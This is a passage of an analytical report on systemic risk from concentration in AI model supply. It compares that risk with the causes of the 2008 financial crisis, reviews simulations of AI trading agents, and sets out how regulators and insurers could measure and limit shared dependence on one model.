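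This mismatch causes trouble more slowly than a bank's. Depositors who leave take cash that the bank already owes them, but customers who leave an AI provider only stop paying new bills. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its computing costs in that half were about $12.1 billion, so at that rate the money would last more than five years with no customers. But its commitments will raise spending steeply, and how long the money would last depends on when the payments fall due.

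Even if an AI provider went bankrupt, its models could keep running. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, nearly seven times the $2.4 billion it spent on computing to serve its customers. Most of its computing spending went to research on future models. As long as some customers stayed, creditors would therefore have good reason to keep the existing models running, just as bankrupt American airlines have kept flying.

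### Investors who are also suppliers and rivals

In 2008, trouble at one institution spread to others through its debts. The American insurer AIG had promised many banks that it would cover their losses on mortgage securities, and each bank could see only its own contract. When AIG ran short of cash, the US government lent it $85 billion, largely because nobody knew which banks would fail if AIG did.

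Most deployers have no such ties. A hospital does not owe money to a software firm because both use Claude, so one can go out of business without harming the other. Cecchetti and colleagues call this structure hub-and-spoke. Each small firm depends on the large one in the middle but not on the others, so trouble spreads from the large firm to all the small ones but not from one small firm to the rest. There are exceptions. For example, a hospital that cannot send bills will eventually pay its own suppliers late.

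Among the providers, however, the same few companies are often each other's investors, suppliers and competitors. Fortune (2026) noted before the share sale that Amazon and Google were early investors in Anthropic. Both also rent it computing power. Kahn reports that at least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's $475 billion in cloud commitments, about 82%, is to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. All four develop their own AI models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of its shares as mainly "strategic business partners", although these shares carry almost no votes.

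If Anthropic got into trouble, a company like Amazon could lose the value of its Anthropic shares and a very large customer at the same time. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* quotes an Amazon filing that reports a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. A fall in Anthropic's value would turn such gains into losses.

It is much less clear that this would stop other AI services. Amazon's data centres would still exist, and the machines that Anthropic no longer paid for would be available to its rivals, probably at a lower price. A failed bank's lenders include other banks, which lose money, whereas an AI provider's competitors lose a rival and may find computing power easier to get. The companies most at risk would be those that had borrowed to build data centres for the failed provider.

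A loss of confidence in the whole industry would be more serious, because providers would all run short of money at once. They might cut research first, since serving existing customers seems to pay for itself, but they might also raise prices, retire less profitable models or delay new data centres. Several of a deployer's suppliers would then get worse together, even though none had gone down. No provider has yet been through such a slump, so the size of this danger is unknown.

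### Borrowed money and forced selling

Leverage explains much of the speed of the 2008 crash. Suppose a bank has borrowed $96 to buy $100 of assets, and its lenders will let it hold assets worth at most 25 times its own money. If the assets lose 1% of their value, they are worth $99 and the bank's own money shrinks from $4 to $3. It can then hold only $75 of assets, so it has to sell $24 worth, nearly a quarter of what it owns.

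Those sales push prices down further, and other banks that own the same assets then have to sell too. The similarity that Haldane described was harmful because it spread losses this way. If the banks had owned different assets, one bank's sales would not have lowered the value of another's holdings.

The comparison with finance fails mainly because an AI outage does not set off forced selling. A hospital whose drafting tool stops does not have to sell anything, and its trouble does not lower the value of a bank's assets. The harm can be large, but it stays roughly in proportion to the number of firms affected and the length of the failure, whereas in 2008 the final losses were many times the original ones.

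Some of the supply side is financed with borrowed money. The investor newsletter Augment Pulse reported in June 2026 on a planned deal in which a separate company would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would hold three classes of debt, and the deal was reportedly meant to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. The newsletter did not confirm that the deal had closed. Separate companies with layers of debt were also common before 2008, and they made it hard to see who would bear a loss. But if this borrower defaulted, its creditors would own chips that they could lease to someone else. Their losses would depend on how fast the chips became obsolete.

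### When the users of AI are investors

The argument that AI deployers have nothing to sell fails for trading firms. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms already account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Ordinary savers are also asking AI for advice. If their AI agents all sell on the same day, they could create the forced selling that AI supply otherwise lacks.

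This has happened with much simpler technology. In October 1987, American investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion in funds that used portfolio insurance, a formula for selling shares when prices fell. Those sales lowered prices further, which triggered more sales. The Dow Jones index fell by more than a fifth in one day.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a modern version of the problem in a market of 20 assets, with returns based on those of real American companies from 1990 to 2022. Each client has an AI agent that forms a view of the assets, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. In the standard case, agents manage 5% of the market's value, and 80.5% of them use the same provider, matching the largest chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026.

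Half of the agents follow a volatility target, a rule that cuts a client's holdings when prices swing more widely. If a client's limit is 12% annual volatility and the portfolio reaches 18%, the agent sells a third of the shares. Three agents in ten halve a client's holdings when the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. Either rule makes sense for one client, but when thousands of agents follow them, their sales make prices swing more, and other agents then reach their limits.

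Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days. When agents managed 1% of the market, the fall exceeded 0.62% of the market's value only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Kohli also tested an older kind of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients. The AI agents caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, only because they checked and traded continuously.

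Provider diversity made no detectable difference. When Kohli replaced the one dominant provider with ten equal ones, the size of these falls changed by 0.2%, with a margin of error of about 5%. The models' views mostly move money from one share to another. Market-wide selling came from the risk rules, which agents follow whichever model they use. When Kohli changed these rules by giving clients different limits, spreading large sales over five days and capping the agents' trading on hectic days, the falls shrank by 63%.

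Concentration did matter when Kohli fed false pessimistic information to a single provider's agents for five days.

| Who received the false information | Fall in the market |
|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers | 0.19% |
| A provider with 40% of agents | 0.67% |
| A provider with 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| Every provider | about 1.2–1.3% |

Spreading clients over more providers limits the damage from one corrupted model, but not from a false report that reaches every model or a rule that every agent follows.

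Kohli also ran 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen features, and checked which measurements from the first half of each run predicted the falls in the second half. Provider concentration had no predictive value. A measure that combined the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in those falls, though this measure had an advantage because its formula came from the same theory as the simulation.

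The agents in the study follow simple rules and are not language models, and nobody yet has data on how much real agents trade together. The design may also favour the finding that providers do not matter. Each client has a fixed long-run fraction of their money in stocks, so in normal runs a model cannot lead every client to abandon stocks. The experiment with false information suggests what might happen if one did. The agents' effect also depended on the kind of crash. When Kohli replayed real prices with agents managing 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, but made the 2008 low slightly shallower because they had sold early and started buying again before it.

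### Would AI investors run?

Kohli's agents sell because they were given a rule, but Anand and colleagues used the fund game described above to test whether AI investors would choose to join a run. In one version, the thirty investors who could leave were programs that tried actions and learned from the rewards, using a simple kind of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. In the other, they were thirty copies of DeepSeek's language model R1, which read a description of the game and reasoned about it.

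The Q-learners were prone to runs when the fund had some chance of paying nothing. They left the fund even when waiting was the better choice regardless of what the others did. Each time a Q-learner waited and got nothing, it lowered its estimate of what waiting was worth. It then waited less often, so it rarely had the chance to learn that the loss had been bad luck. Making the losses milder while keeping the average return the same led the Q-learners to leave much less often.

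The language models mostly avoided this trap because they calculated the average return instead of learning from bad outcomes. Their weakness was that their choices were hard to predict. All the copies made the same choice when the fund's prospects were very good or very bad. In between, where leaving and waiting can each be sensible depending on what the others do, some left and some stayed. They had formed different beliefs about one another, even though they were copies of one model with identical instructions and the researchers had turned the randomness setting down to zero. Giving each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects made their reasoning more alike and their behaviour easier to predict.

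This shows that firms with the same model need not act together. A count of providers would treat the thirty copies as a single investor, though they disagreed in the uncertain cases. But their disagreement is a weak safeguard, because it disappeared when the evidence pointed clearly one way, and a crash is more likely when everyone has the same clear reason to sell. The experiment used only one language model and never mixed the two kinds of investor, so it is still unclear how a real market with several models and older algorithms would behave.

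The table sets out how far each of the five sources of risk carries over to AI supply.

| Source of risk | Carries over | Does not carry over | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common exposures | Many firms rely on one model, or on models with the same flaws | Most outages end when the provider repairs the fault | How many lasting decisions, such as loans, rest on shared mistakes |
| Lack of substitutability | Few suppliers, and a real cost of changing | Rivals usually stay open, and fast switching mostly helps | How quickly manual skills and staffing decline |
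| Interconnectedness | Providers share investors, clouds and customers | Most deployers owe one another nothing | Whether a slump would weaken several providers at once |
| Liquidity mismatch | Long commitments, with customers who can leave | Departures do not take away cash or hurt those who stay | How long a provider could last after losing many customers |
| Leverage | Some debt behind chips and data centres | An outage does not force deployers to sell anything | How AI agents that trade will behave in a real crash |

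## What a usable warning indicator would contain

Measurement could answer many open questions about AI supply, such as how much work firms could still do by hand. Market share became the usual statistic mainly because it is easy to get. A useful indicator would also have to cover which work depends on each model and what firms can do when that model stops. Regulators and insurers each hold part of this information.

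### What regulators can see

Official bodies largely agree that supplier concentration is a risk. *Good AI, bad for banks?* (Kerbl, 2025) compared assessments by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board, the Bank of England and the ECB, and found that concentration was among the four dangers they raised most often. But it is hard to measure. The EU's systemic risk board, the ESRB (2025), ranks the difficulty of monitoring AI above concentration among the features that could make a financial crisis worse.

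The ECB's latest work has the same problem. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) draws on recent surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds. EconoTimes reports that the survey results are not directly comparable because the surveys define AI differently and put different questions to different groups. The paper also includes a new indicator of which companies are exposed to AI's opportunities and risks, mainly those in information technology and finance. A bank could use this indicator to decide whom to lend to, but it doesn't show which companies run on the same model. Weistroffer calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

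The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the large economies, similarly reported in October 2025 that authorities had only begun to monitor AI and were hindered by missing data and a lack of shared definitions. It suggested indicators, including some for dependence on outside suppliers, but it has no power to compel companies to answer questions.

The European Union has the most detailed records. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and give it to their supervisors. For important functions, firms must also list subcontractors and rate how hard each supplier would be to replace. European authorities used these registers to pick the first 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft,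 but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

DORA's register comes close to what an indicator needs. If a bank's software vendor discloses that it buys from OpenAI, the register can record that link. But it has no field for the model itself. The rating for replaceability is also the bank's own opinion, and an exit plan that seems sound can fail when the bank tries it.

Under Britain's regime for critical third parties, suppliers designated by the Treasury must map what their services depend on, test those services and report serious incidents. The four cloud companies designated so far also host or sell AI models, so regulators may learn something about those models too. The Bank of England also hears from the industry through its AI Consortium, whose members have discussed provider concentration, according to minutes reported by Raconteur.

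All these bodies oversee finance, so if a hospital and a bank rely on the same model, a financial regulator could at best identify the bank's reliance on it.

### What insurers can see

Insurers have clients in every industry, and they lose money if many clients fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and more than $20 million less than once every 500 years. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is still $10 million a year, but premiums that covered only that would take a century to raise $1 billion.

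On November 23, 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which is about this problem. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the publication's four zones of risk: limited losses that ordinary insurance can cover, failures that have a clear cause but affect many companies, errors that are hard to understand or to blame on anyone, and systemic risks whose size nobody can determine in advance. A provider's outage would probably belong in the second zone, while a mistake shared by every model could be much harder to insure. Zurich also expects risks to change zones as firms get better or worse at recovering.

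The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it is a good account of what worries one large insurer. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost.

Zurich's most relevant suggestion is that insurance could give an early warning through rising premiums, lower limits on cover, new exclusions or stricter demands for documents. This has some appeal, because insurers lose money if they ignore a shared dependency. But prices often follow losses. By the broker Marsh's index, the price of American cyber insurance more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, after ransomware attacks had already cost insurers heavily, so the rise came too late to warn of those attacks.

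Insurers have few AI claims to learn from. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. It also describes a companion study of about 3,000 real incidents, which found that cover bore little relation to what had gone wrong. Seven products explicitly covered model drift, in which a model gets less accurate as the world changes, though the study recorded no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

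Premiums can also rise for reasons unrelated to danger. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, in Insurance Business, reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, is concerned that insurers without independent access to a model may charge extra for their uncertainty. A higher premium might then mean that a model had become riskier, or just that its developer had stopped letting outsiders test it.

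These signals are currently mixed. Standard wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. But Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to introduce limits or exclusions for failures at a single provider. These would be better evidence than a general AI exclusion, because an insurer would have little reason to add them unless it had noticed how many of its clients shared a provider.

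### Five readings

An indicator built for this purpose would have five parts.

| Reading | Who could supply it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Critical work by underlying model | Software vendors and deployers | Every quarter |
| Effective number of providers, for each sector | The regulator, from the same returns | Every quarter |
| Correlation of errors | An independent tester | After each major model release |
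| Shared layers | Providers | Yearly, and after large changes |
| Substitutability, including rivals' spare capacity | Deployers, from drills, and providers | Twice a year |

Model use is hardest to trace in critical work. A hospital may not know which model its drafting tool uses. The model provider knows how many requests the tool's vendor sends, but not which customers they come from. Only the vendor knows both the customer and the model, so a regulator should ask vendors which models each product uses, in what proportions and for which customers.

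British financial rules already require firms to identify their important services and state how long each could be down before it caused intolerable harm. A regulator could apply the same limits to AI, counting a model's work as critical if losing the model would keep a service down for longer than its limit. For a hospital, the limit might be a few minutes for sorting emergency patients and a week for sending appointment letters.

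The regulator could use these returns to calculate the effective number of providers separately for hospitals, banks and other sectors, based on each provider's share of critical work instead of spending. A price cut or a surge in programmers' use of one model would then no longer look like a change in how much hospitals rely on each provider.

To measure the correlation of errors, a tester would run the same cases through the products that hospitals actually use, with their added instructions and documents. A thousand cases would be enough to measure common mistakes. If two products get the same 2% of cases wrong, the test would usually put that figure between 1.1% and 2.9%. But if a drug interaction affects one patient in 10,000, a random sample of a thousand cases has a 90% chance of missing it, so the tester should add rare cases. The cases would have to stay secret so that developers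 couldn't train on them.

Insurers want something similar. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports the broker's complaint that current evaluations put measured performance ahead of how systems behave in real conditions. Tieman and Markou's compression method could help with open-ended tasks, since it compares models without needing the correct answers.

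To find shared dependencies, the regulator would ask each provider which cloud regions, network companies, data suppliers and governments it depends on. It should then list the possible failures, ranked by how much work each could stop, because such a list would be easier to act on than a single score. Suppose one provider does 40% of a sector's critical work and three others do 20% each. If two of the smaller providers run only in the same cloud region, a power failure there could stop 40% of the work, as much as the failure of the largest provider. If one of the two could restart elsewhere within an hour, only 20% of the work would still be stopped after that.

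The list should also include investors and lenders. The ECB describes AI financing as opaque because companies own stakes in one another and have promised to buy from and finance one another. A complete map of shared layers would be very useful to an attacker, so the regulator would have to guard it closely.

### Equal shares, unequal losses

Substitutability can matter more than all the market-share data. Suppose two sectors both divide their critical work among four providers in the proportions just given, so each has an effective number of 3.6. In both, the largest provider fails for 24 hours, and switching to another takes one hour. But 80% of that provider's work can move in one sector and only 10% in the other.

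If the failed provider does a share $w$ of the work, a fraction $m$ of that can move, switching takes $t$ hours and the failure lasts $T$ hours, the share of the sector's work lost during the failure is

$$w\left[1 - m\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)\right]$$

For the sector that can move 80%, this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.8 × 23/24), or about 9% of the day's work. For the other sector it is about 36%, even though both have the same provider diversity.

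The table repeats the calculation for a shorter failure and for one as long as the suspension of June 2026.

| Length of failure | Work lost if 80% can move | Work lost if 10% can move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 24% | 38% |
| 24 hours | 9% | 36% |
| 18 days | 8% | 36% |

Switching speed matters a lot in a short failure, because much of the loss comes from the hour spent switching. In a long failure, nearly all of the loss comes from work that cannot move. But a firm that needs approval before switching would probably take longer than an hour. If approval took 14 days, the better-prepared sector would lose 33% of its work over the 18 days, almost as much as the other sector.

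The same formula can be used to compare a better fallback with an extra provider. If the sector that can move only 10% of its work spread all its work equally over five providers, it would lose 18% of the day's work in a 24-hour failure at one provider, instead of 36%. That is still twice what the other sector loses with its original four providers. As in the outage arithmetic, spreading work over equally reliable providers leaves the average loss unchanged, whereas a better fallback reduces both the average loss and the loss on the worst day.

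### Is there room at the other providers?

The 9% figure assumes that the other providers can take on the extra work. They already do 60% of the sector's work and would have to take on another 32%, so each would need to handle about 50% more than usual. If they have room for only 20% more, they can absorb 30% of the failed provider's work, and the sector loses 28.5% of the day's work. That is about three times the loss its firms planned for, even though they may have done everything right.

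This is also why provider shares still belong in the indicator. If the failed provider had done 80% of the work, rivals with the same 20% spare capacity could have absorbed only a twentieth of it, and the sector would have lost 76% of that day's work. Fallbacks work worst in the most concentrated markets, because smaller providers have little reason to keep enough idle machines to replace the largest one.

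Regulators would have to ask providers how much spare capacity they could make available within an hour at the busiest time of day, and how much backup they have promised. A provider might promise the same spare capacity to a hundred customers, expecting only a few to need it at once. That is reasonable if customers have outages at different times, but if they all rely on the same main provider, they will all need the backup when that provider fails. A high ratio of promised backup to real spare capacity would be a useful warning, and regulators could calculate it before a failure happens.

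### The costs of enforcing diversity

Once a regulator sets a target, firms will look for the cheapest way to meet it. A hospital group told to have two providers could sign a second contract and never send that provider a request. Leung and colleagues make the same point about insurance, where a second source helps only if its capacity is "real rather than nominal". Some banks have reduced their borrowing at the end of each quarter, when regulators measure it, and then increased it again. A regulator could make gaming harder by using surprise drills and choosing which work has to move, since firms would pick the easiest.

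A more practical obstacle is that vendors and providers treat usage as a trade secret. Publishing only totals may not protect them, because if two providers do all of a sector's work, each can subtract its own volume from the total to learn the other's. The regulator could publish the effective number of providers in broad bands and keep the details private, as supervisors already do with much of what banks tell them. But financial regulators have no authority over a company that sells software only to hospitals, so a count covering several industries would need new legal powers or a voluntary arrangement, which the firms with the most to hide might not join.

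Spreading work across models can also mean using worse ones. Suppose an insurer handles a million claims a year, and the best model gets 4% of them wrong while the next best gets 6% wrong. Splitting the claims evenly would add 10,000 mistakes a year. Using the weaker model only when the better one was down, on 1% of days, would add about 200. But an unused standby might not work when needed, so the insurer would be wise to send it some claims every day. Sending it 5% of claims would add about 1,000 mistakes a year, which may be worth accepting to know that the standby works.

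Encouraging more companies to develop frontier models carries a different risk. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first transformative AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The model assumes that only the first team to finish matters. This assumption is a poor fit for companies that share a market for business software, but it may fit better if they are competing to build the transformative AI that some of them hope for.

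This is a serious objection to subsidising new frontier developers. It is much weaker against a rule requiring critical deployers to keep a tested fallback, because the fallback can be an existing competitor or a smaller open model that the deployer runs itself. Such a rule would still give trailing providers some revenue and help them keep competing.

One experienced provider with many customers to report its faults may fail less often than several newer ones. But years of good service are weak evidence about its risk of a government order or bankruptcy, since it may never have faced either. Firms could all use the most reliable provider for daily work if they could switch away when necessary, though they would have to pay someone to keep enough machines ready elsewhere.

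### Drills and records

Most of these costs come from adding providers, through subsidies, caps on market share or rules that make every firm split its work among several providers. Other measures are meant to help firms withstand the failures that providers will sometimes have. Zurich recommends that organisations test whether they can keep critical activities running, override the AI's decisions or switch to an alternative.

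Netflix has long run a program that switches off its own servers at random, so that its engineers find weaknesses during working hours. A hospital could run a gentler test by moving 5% of its note drafting to the backup model for an hour without warning staff. It would record how much work moved, how long that took and how many notes needed correcting. Some drills should use no AI, to find out whether enough people still know how to do the work.

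Separate drills can make backups look more reliable than they are. If a hundred hospitals test the same backup provider on a hundred different days, every test may succeed even if the provider couldn't serve them all at once. A regulator could ask them to drill on the same day, starting with a small share of their work and increasing it in steps so that the drill doesn't cause an outage.

Switching drills do little about shared mistakes. To deal with those mistakes, firms need people to check a random sample of decisions, and they need to record which model and version made each one. A bank that learned its model had been overvaluing houses for six months could then find and review only the affected loans.

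### Limits on exposure to one model

International rules already limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower, generally to a quarter of its core capital. An insurer could similarly limit how much it stands to lose if one provider fails. Suppose it sells $2 million of outage cover to each of 1,000 firms, and 550 of them use the same provider. If that provider failed completely, the insurer could lose $1.1 billion. If the insurer is willing to lose at most $400 million on any one provider, it can cover only 200 of those 550 firms.

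The limit need not force any firm to change provider. In the 24-hour example, a firm that could move 80% of its work lost about 23% of what it would have lost with no fallback. If all 550 firms had proved in drills that they could do this, and if losses grow in proportion to the work lost, the insurer's exposure would fall to about $257 million, which is under the limit. The discount should depend on joint drills, since so many firms might not find capacity elsewhere on the same day. A limit like this mainly protects the insurer, since a hospital that can't get cover may keep using the same model uninsured.

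Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers the combined losses when one provider's failure affects many policyholders. They compared six ways to handle such losses and expect the simplest to come first. Some providers already promise to pay certain copyright claims, and deployers can already arrange second suppliers. Firms in one industry might then form mutual pools. Shared reinsurance, catastrophe bonds and a government guarantee would come later, if at all.

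A catastrophe bond pays an insurer when a measurable event occurs, and Leung and colleagues say that none exists for AI because nobody has agreed on what that event should be. Outages seem easier to define, and in 2023 the reinsurer Hannover Re arranged a small $13.75 million bond that would pay if a cloud outage lasted long enough. A shared mistake, by contrast, has no obvious starting time, and firms might disagree for months about whether it had happened. Joint error rates from regular testing could eventually provide a trigger, though investors would first want some years of results.

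For the largest losses, Zurich's study suggests arrangements between governments and insurers, like those some countries have for terrorism and natural disasters. Leung and colleagues rate a government guarantee as the structure most likely to encourage carelessness, because a firm that expects a rescue has less reason to prepare. They would have firms bear part of the loss. A government could also pay less to firms that had not passed a recent switching drill.
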